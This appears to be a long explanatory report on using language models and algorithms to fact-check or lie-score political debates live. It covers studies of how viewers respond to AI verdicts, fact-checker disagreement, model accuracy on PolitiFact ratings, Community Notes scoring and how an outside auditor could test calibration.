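Nyhan's participants read accurate corrections, but DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested what happens when a chatbot's corrections are often wrong or evasive. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, and another saw fact-checks written by people. A third saw answers from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, and a fourth could click to see those answers. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

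ChatGPT 3.5 was good at spotting falsehoods but rarely confirmed anything:

| Headlines | ChatGPT's answer | Number of headlines | Change in the share of people who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

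Overall, ChatGPT's answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the share of true headlines they believed and the share of false ones shrank by 4.5 points, which could be chance. With the human fact-checks, the gap grew by 18 points. Some of the difference may come from labeling, because the researchers told people when ChatGPT had written the answers but did not say who had written the human fact-checks.

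This result mostly no longer applies. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines by almost 16 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, so it could not have produced that gain. Newer models can search for recent news and give definite verdicts far more readily, as Grok's verdicts on X show. A 2026 model that reliably confirmed accurate claims should give viewers much of the benefit that the human fact-checks did.

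Better models make harmful mistakes rarer, but people still can't easily recognise them. ChatGPT was right in 18 of the 22 cases (82%) where it called a headline false, but people who saw it call a true headline false had no warning that this answer was worse than the others.

The rise in belief after an "unsure" answer could matter for any system that abstains. ChatGPT often hedged with phrases such as "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support. The estimated rise rests on only two headlines, so it is weak evidence. Still, a label for an unsettled claim should not make the claim sound plausible, so "No published figures settle this" is safer than "Possibly true".

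### Accusing people with a machine's help

Lie detectors raise a different question, because someone who accepts a verdict of lying is accusing a person. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues studied this with written statements in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024). Participants each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. A language model trained on the statements was right 67% of the time. It correctly identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements.

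Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement. They earned 50p for a correct answer, and an author they accused of lying could lose a bonus. A quarter judged without the algorithm, a quarter saw its verdict automatically, and a quarter could buy the verdict for 5p. The rest could also ask for it, but the researchers always withheld it.

| | No algorithm | Verdict shown to everyone | Verdict for sale |
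|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| Accusations of lying | 98 | 155 | 162 |
| Correct accusations | 40 | 94 | 83 |
| False accusations | 58 | 61 | 79 |

Without the algorithm, people accused only 19% of authors of lying, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the correct accusations and added only three false ones. This benefit depends on the share of statements that are lies. If 20 of 100 statements were lies and people behaved the same way, they would make about 7 correct accusations and 19 false ones.

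People who paid for the verdict relied on it heavily. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of them accused the author, compared with 40% of those who saw a "lie" verdict without asking for it. The buyers do not seem to have been unusually prone to accuse others. Those who asked for a verdict but did not get one made accusations 28% of the time, not significantly more than the 21% among people in the same group who never asked.

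A lie score on a television broadcast resembles the automatic verdict, since most viewers have not asked for it, while a phone app that scores the person on the screen resembles the verdict for sale. On this evidence, the app would be more dangerous because its users, though a minority, would nearly always repeat its accusations. Politics could change both figures. Party loyalty doesn't affect how people judge a stranger's weekend plans, but viewers who already dislike a candidate may need little persuading that the candidate is lying.

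Other evidence suggests that people resist such accusations, especially firm ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people ten written statements each, about topics such as car accidents and missed deadlines, with a made-up AI verdict and a confidence score. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 54% for some people and 89% for others. People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further their judgments moved from it, particularly when the verdict was "deceptive". Their changes either made the AI's results worse or made no difference. One reason was that people overrated their own ability to spot lies.

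Some of that pattern may come from the scale, which ran from −50 for certainly deceptive to +50 for certainly truthful. Someone who puts the same moderate weight on every verdict ends up further from a −45 than from a −5. Even so, the result fits von Schenk's experiment, where people who were shown verdicts without asking for them accepted 87% of the "true" verdicts and only 40% of the "lie" verdicts. Many viewers would probably ignore a 95% lie score flashed on screen, but the candidate would still have to deal with those who did not.

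### Before, during or after the claim

Whether people follow a rating also depends on when they see it. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants discuss a jackpot, worth over £13,000 on average, and then secretly choose to split it or steal it. If only one steals, that person takes everything. Nearly all contestants promise to split, but 46% steal.

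The researchers trained an algorithm on contestants' faces, voices, words, age and gender, and on the size of the prize. It predicted 66% of the choices correctly on clips outside its training data, compared with 53.5% for people. Age and the size of the prize were among its most useful inputs, so part of its advantage came from patterns in who tends to steal rather than from signs of lying. A similar system used in a debate would score candidates partly on their age.

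In the main experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. For two of the three groups, the algorithm flagged the contestants in four clips, two as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely. Three of the four flags were right. One of these two groups saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it afterwards.

| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
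|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

Flags had much more influence when people saw them before forming their own view. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias, with people who see the flag first looking for evidence that fits it. People who already have a view weigh the flag against it and mostly don't change their minds. Both groups thought the algorithm was about equally accurate, but those who saw the flag afterwards had more confidence in themselves.

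A lie score that appears as a candidate walks on stage would reach viewers before any of the candidate's claims, and they would find it hard to disregard if it were wrong. A fact-check can't appear before the claim it checks unless the broadcaster delays the programme. If it appears a minute after the claim, viewers may have already decided what they think, so it would probably influence them less, whether it was right or wrong. Delaying the debate to show each verdict beside its sentence would therefore make the broadcaster's mistakes more persuasive as well as its corrections.

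The *Golden Balls* experiment is a limited guide to television. It measured immediate guesses, and the verdict that persuades someone most at first may not be the one they remember a week later. Participants saw the flags on a separate screen, before or after the clip, so they never had to read one while someone else was replying. Duke's test viewers did, and they could not always tell which candidate a "False" referred to. None of the experiments in this section showed people an AI's verdicts over live speech.

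### Claims that carry no label

Labels also affect how audiences judge unlabelled claims. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers who know that fact-checkers label false stories should take a missing label as weak evidence that a story is true. If a share *b* of claims is false, and checkers label a share *c* of the false claims and none of the true ones, the chance that an unlabelled claim is false is *b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*). This formula gives the 9% and 18% of unlabelled statements that were false in the two earlier debates. Viewers who overestimate the share of false claims that checkers label will trust unlabelled claims too much.

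In one experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. A "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" warning on half of the false headlines cut the share of people who thought those headlines accurate from 22.0% to 18.7%, but the share rose to 22.9% for the false headlines without a warning. When asked what the lack of a warning meant, more than a fifth of people said someone had checked and verified the headline.

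The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share on social media. The participants knew that fact-checkers had checked three quarters of the headlines.

| Headlines | No stamps | Only "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | |
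| True, stamped | | | 46.0% |

The stamps still did more good than harm, because most of the false headlines had one. Across all false headlines, stamped or not, the share that people would pass on fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If unstamped headlines got the same boost in sharing however many others were stamped, checkers would have to stamp about a third of the false headlines to keep overall sharing of them from rising. That threshold would probably be lower if people knew that the checkers had covered very little, because the boost would shrink. Even so, a team checking a live debate that has time to flag only 3 of 20 false claims should tell viewers how few it has checked.

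When the researchers also stamped true headlines "TRUE", the boost to unstamped headlines disappeared, and people became slightly less willing to share them than if no headlines had been stamped. Similarly, when the algorithm in the *Golden Balls* experiment flagged both likely thieves and likely sharers, people became about three points more suspicious of contestants without a flag. Labelling both true and false claims therefore seems to prevent unlabelled claims from looking verified, but it also makes people slightly more doubtful of them.

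A lie detector would probably cause more of this doubt than a fact-checker, because its on-screen rating makes viewers think about lying even when the speaker passes.

### How long the effect lasts

A correction that works during a debate may lose its effect before people vote. Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (*Correcting campaign misinformation*, 2024) tested a correction during the 2017 British general election to the claim that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. The correction, adapted from one by Full Fact, explained that migration added far less to costs than new treatments, inflation and wages did. The researchers credited it to an independent fact-checker, the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*.

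Of the 1,841 people who completed both surveys, those who saw the correction immediately moved 0.19 to 0.30 points towards the accurate answer on a five-point scale. In the second survey, on average 16 days later, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared (between −0.02 and 0.06). Leave voters, who had backed Britain's exit from the EU, resisted the version credited to the *Guardian* but accepted the other two.

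The second survey took place after polling day, so the correction may have lasted long enough to affect some votes. Because the correction fades, live ratings are more useful in a final debate days before an election than in one two months earlier. Repeating a correction might also help, and Horvath and colleagues suggest testing this. A false accusation might fade in the same way, but opponents can repeat it in advertisements until the vote, while a neutral fact-checker has less reason to keep repeating a correction.

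### Do speakers become more careful?

Supporters of live ratings often hope that speakers will make fewer false claims if they expect to be rated. Let *s* be the chance that the system flags a false statement, *f* the chance that it flags a true one, and *C* the harm a flag does to the speaker. The average harm to the speaker is then *s* × *C* for a false statement and *f* × *C* for a true one, so the incentive to choose the true one is (*s* − *f*) × *C*.

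In one of the experiments on cheating, Gemini 1.5 Flash flagged 86% of liars and 80.5% of honest people. If each flag lost a candidate 1,000 votes, a liar would lose on average only 55 more votes than an honest candidate, so a lie that won 100 votes would be worth telling. With a fact-checking system that flagged 60% of false claims and 2% of accurate ones, the difference would be 580 votes. Deterrence therefore depends on accuracy, and a rating that flags nearly everyone gives speakers almost no reason to be careful.

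A flag also has to hurt the speaker to be a deterrent. Nyhan and colleagues point out that fact-checks would threaten a politician's reputation more if they made voters think less of the politician, but Trump's supporters didn't think less of him after fact-checks. A presidential candidate with loyal supporters may have little to fear from a "False" label, though a candidate for governor has more to lose if Wintersieck's results hold.

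Speakers could also respond in ways that make the ratings less useful. If a "half true" rating doesn't hurt a candidate, they can replace a false number with a true but misleading one. They could also switch to a claim like "People don't feel safe in this city any more", which crime figures can't settle. The first change would at least give viewers an accurate number, but the second would leave them with less to check.

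Von Schenk and colleagues speculate that easier accusations might discourage insincerity, or might spread distrust and deepen political divisions, but they did not measure either. Organisers of local debates could test this directly by announcing live ratings at a random half of the debates. Fact-checkers who did not know which debates had ratings could then count the false, misleading and uncheckable claims in each transcript.

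## Claims on which fact-checkers disagree

If "False" labels push candidates to swap false numbers for true but misleading ones, a rating system will face more claims that are only partly right, which are the claims human fact-checkers disagree about most. PolitiFact's six-point scale has three ratings for such claims. The definitions below follow those given to language models in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows how many PolitiFact claims in the paper's test had each rating.

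| Rating | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 639 |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification | 910 |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | 907 |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts | 929 |
| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 821 |

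The choice between Half True and Mostly False depends on whether the missing facts are "important" or "critical", which a fact-checker can't look up in a database. Two careful fact-checkers using the same police figures could reasonably choose different ratings.

### How often fact-checkers agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column. Only about one statement in ten had a rating from both. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often in the range of Half True and Mostly False. A draft of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lim considered that much too low for social science.

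A larger comparison found more agreement. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues compared 11,639 articles from the fact-checking site Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between 2016 and August 2022. They found 749 Snopes claims that matched a PolitiFact claim. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of these (69.6%), and the team read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

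| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes published earlier, when the claim was still unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two sites agree closely, which is fair if the question is whether they contradict each other. The 59 differences in focus also matter for a label on a screen. One claim was that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it False because their salaries had not changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because their office budgets had gone up. Both sites had the facts right, but a viewer would have seen different labels.

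The one real contradiction came from different readings of the word "anyone". Ben Carson had written that anyone caught taking part in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both rated the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

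These comparisons cover only claims that both sites chose to check. The sites' choices overlap much more for a very prominent speaker. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post had also checked 77.4% of the Donald Trump statements that PolitiFact checked. The two outlets agreed only moderately on how deceptive his statements were, but almost completely on whether they were true.

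Fact-checkers also agree less when each person does more of the work alone. The professionals whom Renault and colleagues hired to judge posts on X agreed 59% of the time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two people relabelled 50 claims from chatbot answers, and their labels matched each other and the original ones on 94%. They were given the original evidence and could label opinions "Unevaluable". So much of the disagreement probably arises before labelling, when fact-checkers decide what a sentence means and which evidence to use.

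### Language models on PolitiFact's scale

DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, dating from July 2024 to March 2025, to choose the correct rating for each of 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models could also answer "Not enough information", which apparently counted as wrong.

| Model | Evidence | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (weakest) | None | 20% | 0.14 |
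| GPT-4o | None | 27% | 0.26 |
| o1 (strongest without search) | None | 42% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o Search | Its own web search | 77% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search and six PolitiFact summaries | 92% | 0.92 |

Always answering "False" would have been right 31% of the time, and most models without search did no better. Models trained to reason before answering gained little from that reasoning. Search helped OpenAI's models a lot, but Google's models did slightly worse with search and almost never cited a page.

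The 77% is a poor guide to live rating, because 46% of GPT-4o Search's answers linked to the very PolitiFact article that contained the verdict. The problem is worse for the 92%, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating and the right summary was among the six 98% of the time. The models mostly had to recognise the claim and copy the label. DeVerna and colleagues infer that models reason well enough and lack only the right information, but the test can't establish that, since the information included the answer. The result does support preparing verdicts before a debate, as Full Fact does.

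Even then, GPT-4o Search recognised only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims, but it never applied that rating wrongly. It probably missed the rest because the rating involves calling a claim ridiculous, which depends more on tone than on evidence.

The models were also bad at abstaining. They answered "Not enough information" on about a tenth of claims or fewer, and usually gave a verdict even when the relevant summary was missing. A live system would have no relevant summary for a claim nobody has checked before.

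Newer models do better on an easier task. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested seven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on PolitiFact claims at the clear ends of the scale. The test left out claims rated Half True and Mostly False, which divide human fact-checkers most. The models chose only between true and false, and their balanced accuracy was 62% to 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

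Averages can also hide whether a model errs more on true claims or false ones. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini recognised 92% of the claims PolitiFact rated False or Mostly False, but only 52% of those rated True or Mostly True. At those rates, in the earlier example of a debate with 20 false statements in 100, it would flag about 18 false statements and 38 accurate ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. It might do better on everyday accurate statements, because PolitiFact tends to choose claims that look doubtful.

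### Whether the claims are simple facts

Some critics think the ratings themselves are the problem. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Uscinski and Butler argue that fact-checkers often treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They think both habits rest on an assumption that facts are never ambiguous, so a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker's reading must be lying to some degree.

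In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler (2013) had drawn some of their examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had generalised from anecdotes without counting anything. Her own study found that fact-checkers' verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns were highly consistent with each other.

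Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied to Amazeen that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. He also objected that she had ignored predictions and claims about disputed causes. He is right that agreement can't prove accuracy. But shared bias is a weak explanation for agreement on a claim like "crime doubled", where anyone can look up the count, and a much stronger one for agreement on why crime rose.

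Disagreement among fact-checkers is useful to a rating system. If competent people with the same evidence choose different labels, a single confident label misstates what is known. Disagreement may also vary by topic. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and others in which fact-checkers agreed on whether climate change exists but not on the consequences of the national debt.

### Splitting the crime sentence

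The candidate's sentence, "Violent crime has doubled in this city since my opponent became mayor," combines a number, a time span, a definition and an implied cause. The number is easier to check than the rest. The working journalists in the National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* put hard numbers among the easiest things to verify.

Suppose the police recorded 480 violent crimes in the year before the mayor took office, 400 in the mayor's first year and 820 last year. Suppose also that 250 of the 820 are offences that the police began to classify as violent only three years ago. The increase then depends on two choices:

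| Starting point | All recorded violent crimes | Without the newly counted offences |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the mayor took office | Up 71% | Up 19% |
| Mayor's first year | Up 105% | Up 43% |

Crime "doubled" in only one of the four cells. One fact-checker might rate the sentence Half True and another Mostly False, and both could defend their rating. But violent crime rose in all four cells, so a system can safely confirm the increase. It can rate "doubled" only if every reasonable way of checking the claim gives the same answer. Here the answers differ, so it should show the range and explain why.

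| Part of the sentence | What a system needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number ("doubled") | Police counts for both years | A verdict, if the counts are comparable |
| Time span ("since my opponent became mayor") | The date and a choice of starting year | A verdict if all reasonable years agree, otherwise the figures |
| Definition ("violent crime") | Any changes in what the police counted | Context about the change |
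| Hint that the mayor caused the rise | An estimate of crime under a different mayor | No verdict |

The last row calls for abstention even if the other three parts are perfectly accurate. Nobody can observe the city under a different mayor.

The same test gives workable rules. A system should abstain from true-or-false verdicts on opinions, predictions and the causes of events, except where strong research settles the cause. It should also abstain when it has found no evidence either way or when reasonable definitions lead to opposite verdicts. It should rate all other claims. The difficulty is space, because a twelve-word sentence now needs four answers. "Recorded violent crime is up 19% to 105%, depending on how you count" fits on one line, but viewers would have little time to think about it before the mayor replied.

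### Other answers than true or false

Finer labels solve part of the problem. "Overstated", which Verum Signal uses, would suit a candidate who says "doubled" when every reasonable count shows a smaller rise. "Not verifiable" would suit the mayor's private reasons for cutting the police budget. But the lines between labels can be unclear. AEI, a right-leaning American think tank, published an objection to FactCheck.org's 2025 headline that there was "no evidence" for Trump's claims of rigged job numbers. The objection was that "no evidence" is an opinion, because nobody can search all existing information. That is too strict, because a fact-checker can truthfully report that a politician offered no evidence and that a search found none. But the objection is a good reason to write "We found no published evidence" on the screen until something contradicts the claim. When the rapper DMX had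 a heart attack in 2021, Snopes rated a claim that he had just had a COVID-19 vaccine "Unproven", and three days later PolitiFact could rate it "False".

A channel could also show the evidence without a verdict. Supporters can cite the journalism institute Poynter (2017), which warned that readers may look only at the rating, and that choosing one is an editorial method, not a scientific one. Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, conceded that ratings are imperfect but defended them. Viewers in Duke's tests wanted ratings, and figures shown without a verdict can mislead. A caption reading "400 violent crimes in 2019, 820 last year" would be accurate but mislead anyone who did not know that the police had changed their definition.

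Where research conflicts, the screen could show how expert opinion divides. The Fulcrum describes a newspaper whose fact-checkers relied on one recent study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and did not mention earlier Israeli research that pointed the other way, so readers could easily have thought the matter was settled. Showing both sides risks false balance, however, since "experts disagree" could describe a split of 50 to 50 or of 98 to 2. A useful display needs to show the proportions, which requires surveying experts before the debate. That is feasible for a perennial subject like the minimum wage, but not for something a candidate says for the first time on air.

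### Notes that opposing sides both find helpful

Community Notes on X avoids appointing an expert at all, because a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain the method, which is a form of matrix factorisation. Ratings count as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software looks for the numbers that best fit this equation across all the ratings:

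rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without data on which party the rater supports. It represents that viewpoint as a number, and in practice negative numbers correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. Support from only one side counts toward a note's slant, not its helpfulness score, and only the helpfulness score has to pass a threshold for the note to appear.

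Suppose 90 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, 10 right-leaning raters have +1, and the baseline and generosity add up to 0.4 for everyone.

| | Left-leaning raters who call it helpful | Right-leaning raters who call it helpful | All raters | Note's slant | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |

Note A would win a majority vote, but Note B scores much higher here. The real software also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

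Community Notes uses a strict form of abstention. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that about 10% of human-written notes with enough ratings end up rated helpful and 9% not helpful. The other four fifths stay undecided and hidden, and some of them are presumably accurate corrections that one side did not like.

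Uscinski's objection applies here too, because the rule measures agreement across political lines, not accuracy, and both sides can be wrong about the same claim. A study that Miller and colleagues cite is somewhat reassuring. It found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, though health claims have better sources than most political ones.

The method is too slow for a debate. X's AI writer waits 45 minutes before trying a post again, and one to three hours before revising a note that hasn't succeeded. A broadcaster could recruit raters with known viewpoints in advance and show them each proposed label before it aired. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a minute is very little time for twenty people to read the evidence.

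### The field trial of AI-written notes

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and people still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a note was worthwhile and wrote it. The system skipped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 7% because there was too little evidence.

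Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes published by an AI system with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. The raters could see which notes came from an AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe the result as a gain across the political spectrum, which is true on average, but their fitted equation implies that raters far enough to the right scored AI notes lower than human ones.

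A smaller share of AI notes than human notes appeared publicly (13% compared with 18%). The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, and the difference in the share that would have appeared could be due to chance.

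Raters praised the AI notes for better sources and more neutral language. But among unfavourable ratings, they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%), so the gain seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from fewer errors. They were also more likely to say an AI note was not needed than a human one, often because the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. Debates often include sarcasm and exaggeration, and a system that corrected candidates' jokes would soon lose its audience.

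AI now writes much of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared in June 2026, using 22% of the ratings. They were measuring their own product, but they used a public scoring method.

### Political bias in the verdicts

Much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several such tests. In one, most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers to eleven political quizzes. In another, 76% of 43 models preferred the Democrat in the 2024 presidential race. The quizzes were designed for people, and a model that favours higher taxes might still read a crime table correctly. These results are a reason to test a model's verdicts for bias, but they do not show that the verdicts are biased.

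Bias could also come from the sources. DeVerna and colleagues found that the OpenAI models with search mostly cited highly reliable outlets whose audiences leaned left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. This may be because reliable outlets have more left-leaning readers. But if those outlets cover one party's mistakes more thoroughly, the search will find more evidence against that party.

A model might also judge the speaker instead of the claim. AlDahoul and Zaki attached invented profiles to identical claims. All seven commercial models were more doubtful when the poster had two earlier posts rated false, but none was more doubtful when the poster had a lower-status job. Six of the models scored how likely a claim was to be false on a scale of 0 to 100, and the record of false posts raised their scores by between 1.3 and 7 points. A speaker's record is evidence, but using it could give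 two candidates different labels for the same claim. A developer could avoid this by removing the speaker's name once the system has identified who "my opponent" is.

Choosing which claims to check can also be partisan. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks on every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and found no sign that it checked Republicans more often than Democrats. Fame mattered far more than party. 20% of members received 90% of the checks, and most received none. The study did not examine whether the ratings were fair.

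Comparing how often a system wrongly rates each party's accurate claims false is a better test of bias than comparing each party's total number of false ratings. Different totals would not prove bias, because one party's candidates may make more false claims in a given year. However, measuring wrongful ratings requires an independent judgment of whether each claim is accurate, which is what people dispute when a claim is contested.

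### A single referee or silence

One argument against relying on a single arbiter is that it can be wrong. In September 2020 PolitiFact rejected the idea that someone had manipulated the coronavirus. Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* describes how PolitiFact withdrew the article in May 2021 because scientists now disputed the point more widely. Critics such as the journalist Jesse Singal (*Why Would I Possibly Trust Bill Adair Or PolitiFact*) object to letting PolitiFact or its founder decide what platforms should suppress. Labeling a debate doesn't suppress it, but if every channel used the same system, they would all show the same mistake, and viewers would have no second verdict to compare it with.

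Defenders reply that silence also has a political effect, because it helps a candidate who invents a figure when the opponent does not know the right one. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that thousands of claims in the 2022 campaigns went unchecked, and Greene and colleagues found that PolitiFact did not check any member of Congress from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming in four years. Human checking is shrinking too. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active projects in June, down from 441 at the end of 2025, and the Washington Post has dropped the Fact Checker column that Lim studied.

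The reply is strongest for claims that published evidence can settle, where a missing correction leaves viewers worse informed than they could be. It is weaker for the hint that the mayor caused the crime wave, because the mayor can dispute that on stage and an official-looking "False" would be just another opinion. For claims in between, a channel could show the verdicts of two independent fact-checkers when they differ, such as "Half True" next to "Mostly False", with a line explaining that the two had started counting from different years.

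## How an outside auditor could test a live rating system

Even if a channel shows two fact-checkers' verdicts side by side, viewers can't tell how often the channel's labels are right. The company behind the software could publish an accuracy figure, but it would choose the claims, the judges and the test date itself. An outside auditor could make those choices instead, without access to the model's inner workings.

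### Logging verdicts before anyone knows the answer

The company has to log every verdict as the software produces it. For the candidate's sentence about crime, the log would include the transcribed words, the speaker, the time, the label, the sources, the software version and the stated chance that the claim is false, such as 90%. It would also include the claims on which the system abstained. Without the percentage, an auditor can count wrong labels but can't test calibration. Verum Signal's sample verdicts have a label, a one-line summary and sources, but no percentage.

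The company must not be able to edit the log later. Otherwise, once newspapers had checked a claim, it could delete an embarrassing verdict or change a 90% to a 60%. To prevent this, the company could send the auditor a copy of the log the same evening, or just a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The auditor should score the original verdict even if the company has since corrected it, because that is what the audience saw.

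### Choosing and judging the claims

The auditor's staff mark every checkable claim in the full transcript, then randomly sample both the claims the system rated and those it skipped. They check skipped claims because the software that selects claims misses important ones. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026), a small Google model failed to flag the debate line "I have no loans from Russia", and a method for correcting such errors worsened its score for that line.

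Suppose a system rated 500 of the 1,000 checkable claims in a set of debates. If the auditor checks 100 of the other 500 and finds 15 false, the system probably missed about 75 falsehoods, with a plausible range of 40 to 110. truth-bot, a small open-source speech checker, makes this sampling easier by listing every statement it left out and why. Published fact-checks can't replace the sample because they cover few claims, most of them doubtful. AllSides' *Fact-Checking 22 Claims Made in Trump-Harris Debate* (2024) shows how few claims one outlet may check in a debate.

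At least three fact-checkers then judge each claim, with as much research time as they need. They don't see the system's verdict, since the *Golden Balls* experiment found that people who see a flag first tend to move towards it. They don't see the speaker's name either, so the auditor rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, as LiveFC does. They may still guess who was talking, so the auditor should ask them to guess and check whether those who guessed right judged differently.

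The panel can also be wrong. Caulfield thought his agent's 82 photo checks were "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". A second panel should therefore review the evidence from both sides wherever the system and the first panel disagreed, along with a random sample of the claims on which they agreed. If it reviewed only the disagreements, its corrections could only raise the system's score.

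Six months later, the panel checks its answers again, because the facts may have changed. Lead Stories' *Corrections Policy* gives the example of a fact-checker who debunks a rumour that a celebrity has died, and may need to update the article when the celebrity really does die. The panel would have to judge such a claim as of the day of the speech. Police forces also revise their figures, so the panel should record both what the evidence showed that day and what turned out to be true. It should use the second answer to test calibration, because a stated 90% is supposed to allow for the chance that later evidence will overturn the rating.

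### Scoring 500 claims

Suppose the auditor checks 500 rated claims and finds the following:

| Stated chance that the claim is false | Claims | Actually false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated chance and the actual share, weighted by the number of claims in each group. The gap is 10 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04, which seems excellent.

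The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a false claim and 0 for an accurate one. Lower is better. A false claim rated 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and an accurate claim rated 90% adds 0.9² = 0.81. For the 60% group, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The score is therefore

(160 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 + 180 × 0.16 + 120 × 0.36) / 500 = 0.212.

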